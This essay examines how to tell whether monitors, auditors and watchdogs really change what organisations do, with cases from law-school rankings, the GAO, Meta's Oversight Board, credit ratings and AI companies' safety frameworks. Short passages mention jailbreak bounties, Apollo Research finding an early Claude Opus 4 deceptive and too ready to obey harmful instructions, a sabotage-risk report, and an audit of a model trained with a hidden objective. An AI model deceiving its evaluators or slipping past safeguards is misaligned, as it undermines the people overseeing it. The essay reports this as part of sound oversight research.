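The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic explanation of decoupling in a 1977 paper, *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt much of their formal structure because the people around them regard it as proper. A firm that sets up a safety committee looks responsible to lenders, regulators and customers whether or not the committee makes anyone safer. But the expected structures often get in the way of the work or contradict one another, so managers keep them separate from the daily work. Staff carry on using their own judgement, their superiors avoid inspecting too closely, and everyone assumes in good faith that colleagues are doing their jobs.

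Decoupling in this sense can happen without anyone lying. An editor may sincerely believe in the new corrections policy and still have nobody on the desk with time to apply it. A monitor that checks only the documents can make things worse, because it rewards the organisation for producing documents. The practical test is to examine something the organisation did not prepare for inspection, such as a random sample of a broadcaster's interviews.

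Sometimes conduct does change, but people aim the change at the measure. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examines this in American law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. The paper uses "reactivity" for the way people change their behaviour because they are being evaluated or measured. Its interviews with deans, professors and administrators showed that schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high admissions test scores, which counted in the ranking. Some put weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose students the ranking did not count at the time. Some gave their own graduates temporary jobs, which improved the employment figures, and schools spent heavily on glossy brochures for the academics who voted in the reputation survey.

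These changes in conduct were real and costly. They are strong evidence of the ranking's influence, but it is hard to see how most of them helped anyone become a better lawyer. The ranking also changed what it was supposed to measure. Applicants used the previous year's rank to choose a school, so a school that slipped by a place or two for trivial reasons could get weaker applicants the next year and then deserve its lower rank.

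Brill's defence of gaming therefore depends on how closely each criterion matches what readers need. The match is nearly perfect for ownership but was poor for the law schools, because a school could raise its median test score without teaching any better. A monitor can estimate the match beforehand by working out the easiest way to satisfy each criterion and asking whether it would be content if every organisation did exactly that.

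### Corrections and the choice of targets

A correction is firmer evidence than a policy, because editors have looked at a particular claim, accepted that it was wrong and changed it. Groups with a strong point of view often obtain corrections. The Committee for Accuracy in Middle East Reporting and Analysis (CAMERA), a pro-Israel group founded in the United States in 1982, sends evidence to news organisations and asks for corrections in print or on air. It lists 46 outlets that it says have issued corrections.

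Some of these corrections were clearly justified. For years, newspapers quoted Moshe Ya'alon, a former head of the Israeli army, as telling an interviewer in 2002 that the Palestinians must be made to understand that they are "a defeated people". He never said this. CAMERA traced the publications that had used the quotation, and the New York Times, the Boston Globe, Time and others corrected it.

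CAMERA chooses which errors to pursue, so its corrections can make coverage lopsided even if every one of them is right. Suppose a newspaper makes 20 errors a year in covering a conflict, ten favouring each side. A group that supports one side gets eight of the ten errors that hurt its cause corrected, and nobody complains about the ten that help it. The newspaper is now more accurate, with 12 uncorrected errors instead of 20, but ten of those 12 favour the group's side. The effect may grow if reporters learn which mistakes bring a flood of complaints and check for those more carefully than for others.

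People who have dealt with CAMERA disagree sharply about it. Daniel Okrent, the first public editor of the New York Times, thanked it in a 2006 book for its even tone and open communication. Jeffrey Dvorkin, then the ombudsman of the American broadcaster NPR, said in 2002 that it relied on selective citations, and he compared its campaign to McCarthyism. Besides asking NPR for corrections, CAMERA had supported a boycott of the network and demanded that it dismiss its foreign editor. When a monitor combines requests for accuracy with threats to funding, an outsider can't easily tell whether editors were persuaded by the evidence or gave in to the pressure.

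A total count of apologies is weak evidence of how an organisation behaves. BBC Arabic, which CAMERA also monitors, apologises about twice a week. The rate may reflect poor journalism, but it also depends on how many articles the service publishes, how hard its critics look and how readily the BBC admits a fault. If the total halved next year, the journalism might have improved, or CAMERA might have moved some staff to another broadcaster. Repeated mistakes are better evidence. If editors correct the same mistake about the same subject every few months, they are fixing articles without changing how journalists write them. A better measure still would be the error rate in a random sample of articles, checked by people who don't know which side each error helps.

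A monitor on the other side might balance the corrections, and one tried for a while. Ahmed Bouzid founded Palestine Media Watch in October 2000 to challenge what it saw as pro-Israel bias in the American press, mostly by organising letters to editors and publishing analyses of coverage. He wanted to change a "paradigm" in which Israelis defend themselves and Palestinians attack. Robert Handley's 2010 doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin examines the group's strategies for change and the resistance it met from news organisations.

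Newsrooms can fairly easily resist a group that objects to a paradigm rather than an error. An editor who has printed the wrong casualty figure has a procedure for correcting it, but choosing which event to put in the first paragraph, or whether to call something a response, is a matter of news judgement, which editors guard closely. Editors can also discount complaints from people with a declared side. David Landau, when he edited the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, said it was a matter of policy and principle not to respond to CAMERA, and the Jerusalem-based journalist Gershom Gorenberg wrote that reporters would take an occasional snarl from it as proof that they were doing their job. An editor who receives complaints from both sides may conclude that the coverage must be about right, but both sets of complaints could be correct.

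The two groups were also unevenly matched. CAMERA claims more than 65,000 paying members, while Palestine Media Watch's website has been inactive since about 2009. Corrections that depend on rival monitors will tend to favour whichever has more money and patience.

### Accepted, implemented and verified

Auditors and oversight bodies mostly work through recommendations. A recommendation is accepted when the organisation says it agrees and will act, implemented when the organisation has done what the monitor asked, and verified when someone outside the organisation has seen evidence that it was implemented. An implementation rate can be based on any of these, and the choice makes a large difference.

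The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts a recommendation as implemented only when it has been carried out in full. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* gives an implementation rate of 77 per cent, against a target of 80. GAO staff follow up each recommendation at least once a year by interviewing officials and collecting documents, and senior reviewers check any that staff propose to mark as implemented. The main weakness is that GAO judges the success of its own advice, although it publishes the status of open recommendations in a searchable public database.

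The rise from 70 per cent a year earlier doesn't necessarily mean that agencies became more responsive. Until 2024 GAO counted what agencies had done within four years, and now it allows five. Both figures describe recommendations from fiscal year 2020, the 70 per cent after four years and the 77 per cent after five. GAO's reason for the change is sensible enough, since more problems now involve several agencies and take longer to fix. But it kept the target at 80 per cent despite the extra year, and still missed it. Under the old window the rate had been between 75 and 77 per cent from 2020 to 2023, so the drop to 70 was probably a real slowdown.

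Other GAO figures cover different periods. Agencies have implemented about 84 per cent of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations GAO has made since 2010, according to a GAO summary, but that total mixes 15-year-old advice with some that agencies have had little time to act on. The Treasury carried out only four of 34 priority recommendations in roughly a year, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025). The news service Legis1 contrasted NASA's lack of progress on four priority items with the government-wide 77 per cent. That comparison is unfair to NASA, because GAO's priority lists leave out recommendations that agencies have already implemented.

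### The Oversight Board's many rates

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what users may post. The Board's rulings on particular posts bind the company, but its wider recommendations only require Meta to respond publicly to each one within 60 days.

In its first year, the Oversight Board recorded only whether Meta agreed to a recommendation. *Burden of Proof*, a 2024 paper by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues on the Board's follow-up work, describes how agreement turned out to be a poor guide to what Meta did. In 2021, for example, the Board asked for a report on how Meta had enforced all its content rules during the pandemic. Meta replied that it would keep looking for ways to communicate its efforts against COVID-19 misinformation, a narrower subject. The Board then hired a team to check implementation, and began limiting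 each recommendation to one change and stating in advance what evidence would satisfy it.

By December 2023 the Board had made 242 recommendations. Shiffman and colleagues report that public information or data confirmed that Meta had fully implemented 17 per cent and partially implemented another 10 per cent. Meta said it had done, or was already doing, the work for a further 19 per cent, but published no proof. A third were in progress, and Meta had declined, ignored or reframed about a fifth.

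These figures give very different implementation rates, depending on how they are counted. The rate is 17 per cent if only full, verified implementation counts, and 27 per cent if partial implementation counts too. Leaving out unfinished recommendations raises the 27 per cent to 41. Also accepting Meta's claims about the unproven cases raises it to 70 per cent.

Two years later the Oversight Board gave a much higher figure in its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (December 2025), which says that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations. The executive summary does not define that figure. Some of the rise must be real, since so much work was in progress in 2023. But if the Board were still counting only verified cases, Meta would have had to complete about 160 recommendations in two years, after about 65 in the first three, so a looser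 count seems more likely. The 75 per cent should not be compared with GAO's 77 per cent.

The Board has an incentive to report a high implementation rate because it depends on Meta for funding, which is now committed through 2028 (Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026)), and has critics to answer. Few people were satisfied with the Board after five years, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. But its public tracker uses seven categories that separate Meta's unproven claims from demonstrated changes, as the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains, so anyone can calculate a strict rate that excludes the unproven claims.

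Meta rates its own compliance with the Oversight Board's recommendations, and its labels are more generous. Its *Oversight Board recommendations* defines "complete" as full or partial implementation "in line with our response" to the recommendation, so the company can narrow a request in its reply and then complete the narrower version. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a discontinued tool for tracking posts, quick access to its replacement. To meet the request, Meta had to share a full list of former users and admit at least 75 per cent of them within three weeks. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, described improvements to the application process and marked the recommendation complete. The Board had also asked for a survey showing that at least 75 per cent of researchers thought the new tool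 let them continue their work. Meta marked that complete too, citing user feedback and a public log of changes but no survey.

The kind of recommendation matters as much as the label. Of the recommendations that the Board could verify by December 2023, 51 per cent concerned the wording of Meta's content policies and 29 per cent concerned enforcement, meaning how reviewers and automated systems apply those policies. Of those still in progress, 28 per cent concerned wording and 47 per cent concerned enforcement. Shiffman and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that anyone can read a new sentence in the public rules, whereas checking enforcement takes internal data that Meta is often reluctant to share or does not collect. The easiest changes to verify are therefore the ones most open to decoupling.

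The Board has some evidence about conduct that is more persuasive than any of the percentages. It argued that Meta should stop treating the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei", roughly "down with Khamenei", as a threat. After Meta made the change, Instagram posts containing the phrase rose by 29 per cent across the same set of pages, groups and accounts. Meta also accepted most of the Board's advice to stop automatically removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed" (often translated as "martyr") near the name of a banned person or group. The daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views then rose by 19.5 per cent. We would expect both increases if moderators had changed what they removed, but events may also have contributed, since people use both expressions more during protests and wars. A direct count of removals before and after each change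 would be stronger evidence.

Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, writes that over one year Meta became more likely to tell users when it had removed their content because of a government report. Notification rates rose by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram. These rates directly measure what the Board had asked for, although Meta measured them itself.

### Investors and AI principles

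Some monitors can't yet report an implementation rate because they are still trying to get answers. Since 2022 the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks large companies on social and environmental goals, has convened a coalition of investors who press technology companies on the ethics of artificial intelligence. The coalition now includes 64 investors, who together manage $11.3 trillion. According to the alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), 52 of the 76 companies the coalition approached (68 per cent) responded "in some way". Responding doesn't mean accepting a recommendation, though, and the quality of the replies varied widely. The largest American cloud companies mostly avoided talking to the coalition.

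The coalition's stronger result is that 19 of the first 44 companies it targeted published their first AI principles within about a year and a half, and some acknowledged that the investors had prompted or hastened them. Published principles, like the safety frameworks of AI developers, are still only rules, and the Alliance found that details of how companies carry them out remain scarce. The content also doesn't always improve as more companies publish principles. Between the Alliance's surveys, the share of published principles that mention human rights fell from 60 to 53 per cent, although the number that do must have risen, because many more companies had principles by then.

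Since 2024 the coalition has responded by also asking companies to explain who oversees AI, how they apply the principles to particular products and how they assess the effects on human rights. Its success rate will probably fall, because these things are harder to do than publishing a page of principles.

### Raising the rate by asking for less

A monitor that wants a better rate can instead make easier requests. Suppose a monitor inspects a chain of care homes and in the first year makes ten minor recommendations, such as updating a complaints leaflet, and ten major ones, such as hiring more night staff. The chain carries out nine of the minor ones and three of the major ones, so the rate is 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent, which disappoints the monitor's donors. In the second year the homes have the same ten major problems and 20 minor ones, but the monitor makes recommendations only about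 the minor ones. The chain carries out 18, and the rate rises to 90 per cent.

Weighting by importance should expose this. Say that a major recommendation is worth ten points and a minor one is worth one.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Minor recommendations carried out | 9 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Major recommendations carried out | 3 of 10 | None made |
| Simple implementation rate | 60% | 90% |
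| Points earned | 39 | 18 |
| Points earned as a share of the recommendations made | 35% (39 of 110) | 90% (18 of 20) |
| Points earned as a share of all the problems present | 35% (39 of 110) | 15% (18 of 120) |

The weighted percentage in the fifth row doesn't reveal the trick, because the monitor has removed the hard recommendations from both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The total of points does reveal it, because it falls by more than half. A percentage based on every problem the monitor knew about, whether or not it made a recommendation, also reveals it, but only if the monitor publishes its findings separately from its advice, so that outsiders can see which problems it left alone.

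The answer also depends on the weights. If a major recommendation were worth only three points, both years would score 18, and if it were worth less, the second year would score higher. A monitor could therefore make its record look better by changing the weights afterwards. It should set them when it makes each recommendation, or let someone else set them, perhaps the people who live in the homes.

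A recommendation can also be important even if it takes little work to carry out. In 2025 the Board asked Meta to delete one word, "transgenderism", from its policy on hateful conduct. The edit would take minutes, but nearly a year after its first response Meta still listed the request as "assessing feasibility", presumably because the change is politically difficult. A monitor that sorted its recommendations by the work they required would have classed this one as easy.

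An implementation rate can also rise for innocent reasons, since part of a monitor's job is to write recommendations that people can follow. The Oversight Board asks for one change at a time, which makes its recommendations clearer. It also lets Meta complete two simple requests and refuse a third, where a single request combining all three would have counted as partly implemented at best.

GAO protects itself to some extent by pairing its 80 per cent target with one for the total value of savings and other financial benefits. An auditor who recommended only new leaflets would do well on the percentage but fall far short of the dollar target. In fiscal year 2025 that target was $50 billion, and GAO reported $62.7 billion. Before claiming a financial benefit, its staff have to document a link between GAO's work and the change, and they generally take the estimates from sources outside GAO.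 The dollar figure does little for recommendations whose benefits are hard to price, such as safer care or fairer decisions. GAO counts those separately, without weighting them.

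## Is it success when an organisation adopts the monitor's methods?

The case for counting adoption of the monitor's methods as a success is that an organisation that uses them in its daily work can catch faults the monitor never hears about, whereas a recommendation usually deals with one fault. An inspector who visits a restaurant twice a year learns how cold its fridge is on two days. If the staff start measuring it themselves every morning, they know every day, and can throw away spoiled food without waiting for a report. They can also continue after the monitor has lost interest or run out of money. Marten Oosting presumably had something like this in mind when he asked whether ombudsmen should try to become unnecessary.

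### Copying, hiring, buying and legislating

Organisations can take over a monitor's work in several ways, and only some of them change what people do. Copying the method does so most directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, runs bounties that pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all those outsiders together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal in October with an automated system, after comparing it with bounties run between April and September. Unlike a bounty, an automated search can run every time a safeguard changes. The weakness is that Anthropic itself built the system, made the comparison and declared the goal met.

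Hiring the monitor's staff brings in people who know where to look for problems, but the monitor loses them, and the prospect of a job can soften their judgement while they are still monitoring. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, found that credit analysts rated companies more generously in the months before leaving to work for them.

A company that pays for a certificate may change nothing except what its customers believe. Whether it had to improve to get the certificate depends on how willing the certifier was to refuse it, which depends partly on who pays the certifier. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

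When a government writes a monitor's ratings into law, the monitor gains influence over organisations that never asked for its opinion. This is the greatest apparent success and the easiest to misread, because organisations will then want a good rating even if they think the method is worthless. The monitor may also be captured by the organisations it rates, since it can now earn income by giving them the approval they need.

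### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay. John Moody began grading American railway bonds in 1909 and sold the grades to investors, who could stop buying them if they were unreliable. In 1936 US bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, began using the ratings of a few recognised agencies to decide how much capital brokers needed. Pension funds and other investors wrote minimum ratings into their own rules. Borrowers therefore needed a good rating to reach many buyers, whether or not those buyers learned anything from it. The law professor Frank Partnoy calls this a "regulatory license", because the agencies were in effect selling access to a market.

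In the early 1970s the agencies also began to charge the borrowers who issued bonds instead of the investors who read the ratings, partly because photocopiers let investors easily share a subscription. The borrower now chose the agency. This did limited damage while thousands of companies each supplied a small part of an agency's income. But a handful of banks brought in most of the deals for mortgage securities, which are bonds backed by bundles of home loans. According to Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, if an agency employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating of AAA, the bank went to a more compliant competitor.

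Regulators made that top rating more valuable. Under rules from 2001, an American bank had to hold at least $4 of capital against $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 against $100 of AAA securities made from similar loans.

The agencies also shared their methods. A bank could run an agency's rating model on its own computers before submitting a deal, and look for the cheapest mix of loans that would still earn AAA. The banks were applying the monitor's test in-house, as a monitor would hope, but because they used it to find the minimum that would pass, they ended up exploiting the model's errors. The model's designers had relied on data from years of rising house prices, and they badly underestimated how many borrowers would default together if prices fell across the country.

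Investors might have noticed, but few examined the loans, because an AAA rating already satisfied their regulators and their own rules. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given AAA ratings to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. The agencies later downgraded 83 per cent of that year's AAA mortgage securities.

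Private contracts made the damage worse. The insurer AIG had agreed to hand over more collateral if its own rating fell. When the agencies cut that rating on 15 September 2008, AIG owed billions of dollars that it did not have, and the US government rescued it the next day.

In 2006 the credit rating agencies would have scored close to full marks for how widely their ratings had been adopted. The fact that issuers paid for their own ratings can't fully explain what went wrong with mortgage securities, because ratings of ordinary companies were paid for in the same way and held up fairly well. The mortgage business also had buyers who needed a high rating more than the information behind it, and sellers who could try out deals on the agencies' models before submitting them. An agency that turned deals away in 2006 would have lost market share at once, while the penalties came years later.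 Standard & Poor's settled with the authorities for $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's for $864 million in 2017. In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, so it evidently thought that adoption itself had been part of the problem.

### The spread of if-then safety policies

The clearest case of AI companies adopting a monitor's method began in 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that developers commit in advance to matching their safeguards to their models' capabilities. METR was then part of another organisation and was called ARC Evals. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, later described the commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or further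 development if it needs time to build them.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses bioweapons as an example. Before building a model that could help somebody make one, a developer would need strong protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Before releasing the model, the developer would also need monitoring and restrictions to stop misuse. METR wanted each policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, accountability and the company's response, including whether it was prepared to pause. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and offered them as a first step towards regulation.

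Anthropic published the first such safety framework on 19 September 2023, a week before METR made its proposal public. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind the next May. Anthropic (2026) credits its own example, but METR was consulting several parties at the time, so it is hard to tell how much credit each deserves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one way that practices spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Amodei is an interested party, though companies do compete hard for researchers.

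At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records what each framework included.

| Element of the framework | Companies that included it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Plans for oversight and accountability | 12 |
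| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing hard enough not to underestimate the model | 7 |

Companies adopted some expensive elements, such as safeguards and security. But while every company included the elements it could interpret most freely, fewer included those that might force a decision. The least common element is the one that keeps a test from missing a dangerous ability.

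*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a harsher assessment of the frameworks' quality. A company that took the best practice from each of its peers would score 54 per cent on the study's scale, compared with a median of about 18 per cent. The study found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

Governments then began to write the idea into law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar provisions. The California law soon showed that a company can adopt the form of a framework without its content. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards,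 instead of submitting its detailed policy. Gallagher works with the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks breaches of these frameworks.

### What the method changed at Anthropic

The frameworks changed conduct at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. They included classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without the policy.

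Karnofsky explains well how a method becomes routine. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the products and keep them inexpensive to run, other staff had to handle customers whose harmless requests the system blocked, and partners who sold Claude on their own platforms had to run the same checks. These people had different managers and priorities, but the policy gave them a shared goal and an officer to coordinate the work. Anthropic also published a report on the safeguards, and when somebody proposed loosening one, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky works for Anthropic, but he is frank about what failed and isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

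### Dropping the commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, turned the more demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry, and promised to publish a roadmap of goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

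Karnofsky led the change and had argued for it for about a year. He thought Anthropic could not reach the next level of safeguards, which included protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, without a pause that might last years. He expected some rivals to see such a pause as an opportunity. He did not expect it to alarm governments, because the evidence of risk would probably be ambiguous. Nine months after applying the ASL-3 safeguards, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

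He also argued that the commitment was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have hurt the company badly, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He felt that pressure himself, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave Time a simpler reason, that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

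Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another thought that some people had made career decisions because of it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also relays the argument that a company that can't trust itself under pressure to measure its models has a reason to let someone else measure them.

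Karnofsky argues in defence that the policy always had an escape clause. METR's proposal did allow a developer to carry on if reckless rivals made stopping more dangerous, but only after it had exhausted other options and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, note that Anthropic's own clause was in a footnote. The clause was narrow in the first version, and the company broadened it in the second. They think Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding, but prefer an honest change to a promise it would not have kept.

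The critics are right that Anthropic let a false impression stand, and Karnofsky is probably right that the commitment would have failed under pressure. He writes that he does not believe any frontier company would pause significantly because of a policy like this. If he is right, METR's count of eight companies with conditions for halting development was a poor guide to what those companies would do.

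### Outside tests in model reports

Companies have also borrowed individual tests. In May 2025 Anthropic itself ran one of METR's tasks, finding duplicate records in a dataset, for its report on Claude Opus 4. In August OpenAI included METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, a little over two hours, in its system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model. The time horizon, METR's best-known measure, is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, based on how long skilled people took to do the tasks. By December 2026 Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, could treat outside testing before release as standard at the major companies, though he doubted that the tests had "any teeth".

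It is hard to find a release that depended on one of these results. A time horizon describes a model's ability, and a company can publish a record figure and release the model the same day unless its own policy ties a consequence to that figure. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example, concerns how much AI speeds up progress, not the length of tasks it can do. A sceptic in the LessWrong discussion was unsure how time horizons made the world better. A METR employee answered that METR aimed to keep assessing how dangerous current systems are, "to explain not persuade", and to have good information ready if political interest grew. By that standard, METR could succeed without changing any company's release decisions.

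The closest case involves a different evaluator, Apollo Research, which tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much deception that it advised against releasing the model, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic published this advice in its May 2025 report, explained that the early version had been too ready to obey harmful instructions, and said it had since reduced the fault. It released a later version. Apollo's finding may have contributed to the fix, but Anthropic's own staff were also testing the model and might have made the same changes without it.

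### Looking for unwelcome answers

If the restaurant's log shows a safe temperature every day for years, the fridge may work well, or someone may be filling in each week's entries at once without checking the temperature. The practical test of adoption is whether the borrowed method ever produces a result that the organisation dislikes, and how the organisation responds. If the staff sometimes throw food away because of a reading, they have adopted the method.

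Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. In May 2025 it could no longer show that the weapons risk was low, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards despite the burden. The same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, dropping the requirement to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

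The most revealing events took place in February 2026. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, one of its thresholds, but admitted that ruling this out had become "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. To its credit, Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the one the old threshold would have required. Karnofsky had also wanted a new policy for a year, so the timing does not prove that the company raised the threshold to avoid crossing it.

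Changing a rule after it gives an unwelcome answer can be sensible, because early rules are often bad. But if an organisation gets several such answers and always changes the rule instead of its conduct, it has not really adopted the method.

Some organisations will have few unwelcome answers because they have few problems. An outsider can check this by planting a problem and seeing whether the organisation finds it. Medical laboratories are sent samples whose contents the sender already knows, which exposes a laboratory that passes everything. In 2025 Anthropic did something similar when it trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it, and three did. Somebody could have checked a rating agency the same way in 2006 by submitting a bundle of loans designed to fail.

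The test also needs a record that outsiders can see. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, but in November it postponed the start of a model's training until January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A count of written commitments would have recorded the loss in February and missed the delay. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. The blog accepts that there was some delay, since the company had also disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

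A monitor and an organisation can also come to agree because the monitor has moved towards the organisation's position, which is what capture would look like from outside. METR included an escape clause in its proposal from the start, but in October 2023 it also edited the page to stress that such policies were no substitute for regulation, which a captured monitor would be unlikely to do. A donor can look for signs of capture in any monitor by asking for its last few findings that the organisations it examines would have preferred it not to publish.

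## How can a change be credited to the monitor and not to something else?

Organisations reform for many reasons that have nothing to do with a monitor. A lawsuit could cost more than the reform, a competitor may have made the old practice look bad, staff may have pressed for the change for years, or a new law may be about to require it. Monitors also tend to pick organisations that are already in trouble, since those produce the complaints and leaks that start an investigation. Many of these organisations would have reformed anyway, so a monitor that takes credit for every reform after its reports will claim too much.

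### Comparing with organisations nobody monitored

One way to estimate how many organisations would have changed without the monitor is to look at similar organisations it left alone. When NewsGuard launched in Austria, for example, a researcher could have used Swiss news sites as the comparison. If, hypothetically, 25 of 100 monitored organisations reform within a year, and so do 15 of 100 similar unmonitored ones, about 10 of the 25 reforms can be credited to the monitor, though the comparison doesn't show which 10.

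The more the two groups differ, the less reliable the estimate is. Suppose that organisations facing a lawsuit reform 30 per cent of the time and all others 10 per cent of the time, whether or not anyone monitors them. If 75 of the 100 monitored organisations face a lawsuit, but only 25 of the 100 unmonitored ones do, we should expect 25 reforms in the first group and 15 in the second. The gap is still ten, even though the monitor has no effect. A researcher who knew about the lawsuits could compare sued organisations with sued ones. But nobody can adjust for a cause they haven't thought of, which is why the best studies of auditors choose at random whom to audit.

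Chance can also produce a gap between the two groups. If monitoring made no difference and every organisation had a 20 per cent chance of reforming, a gap of ten or more in either direction would still appear in about one in 11 comparisons of this size.

The comparison can also understate a monitor's effect, because unmonitored organisations may reform for fear of being next. If five of the 15 reformed for that reason, only ten per 100 would have reformed without the monitor. The monitor would then have caused 15 reforms in its own group and five in the other, a total of 20 rather than the ten that simple subtraction gives.

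Many monitors have no comparison group and offer a before-and-after count instead. The Access to Medicine Foundation, a nonprofit, ranks 20 of the world's largest drug companies on what they do to get medicines to people in poorer countries. According to its *Our achievements*, only one company had a structured process in 2018 for planning access while a drug was still in development, and 17 had one in 2024. The Foundation recommended such planning in 2018, before the rise, and the rise is too large to be chance. But the pandemic put access to vaccines in the news everywhere during those six years, which could also have led companies to plan for access. The Foundation ranks most companies of that size, so there are few unranked ones to compare them with.

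### Tracing one change through the records

Process tracing, a method from political science, examines a single case. The researcher writes out the supposed chain of causes, tests each step against the evidence, and does the same for rival explanations. World Bank evaluators begin by asking what traces each action in the chain might have left.

Suppose a monitor reports that a hospital group has too few nurses at night, and the group later changes its staffing rule. If the report caused the change, somebody senior must have read it, raised it with the board and persuaded the board to act. These steps should have left emails, a board paper and minutes. If a draft of the new rule is older than the report, the report did not prompt the rule. Researchers call this a hoop test: a claim must pass it to survive, but passing adds little support. The claim that the leaked Prescott memo led the BBC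 to review its standards committee fails such a test, because the chair had ordered the review months before. "Smoking gun" evidence would be hard to explain unless the claim were true, but its absence does not refute the claim.

Bayes' rule is a formula for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In another invented case, a researcher starts with a 30 per cent belief that the monitor mattered, then learns that the organisation reformed within a month of the report. The researcher thinks a reform that fast is 60 per cent likely if the monitor mattered and 30 per cent likely if it didn't. Out of 1,000 such cases, the monitor would have mattered in 300, and 180 of those would show a fast reform. It would not have mattered in the other 700, and 210 of those would show a fast reform. The monitor therefore mattered in 180 of the 390 cases with a fast reform, so the researcher's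 belief should rise to about 46 per cent.

| What the researcher finds | How likely if the monitor mattered | How likely if it did not | Belief afterwards, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform within a month | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| Internal papers that cite the report | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| Both, if neither makes the other more likely | 24% | 1.5% | 87% |
| No citation, after a search of all the papers | 60% | 95% | 21% |

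The internal papers are much stronger evidence than the timing, even though the researcher was less likely to find them. Such papers are eight times as likely to be found if the monitor caused the change as if it did not, while a fast reform is only twice as likely. An organisation in trouble often acts quickly for other reasons, but its staff seldom cite a report that they ignored.

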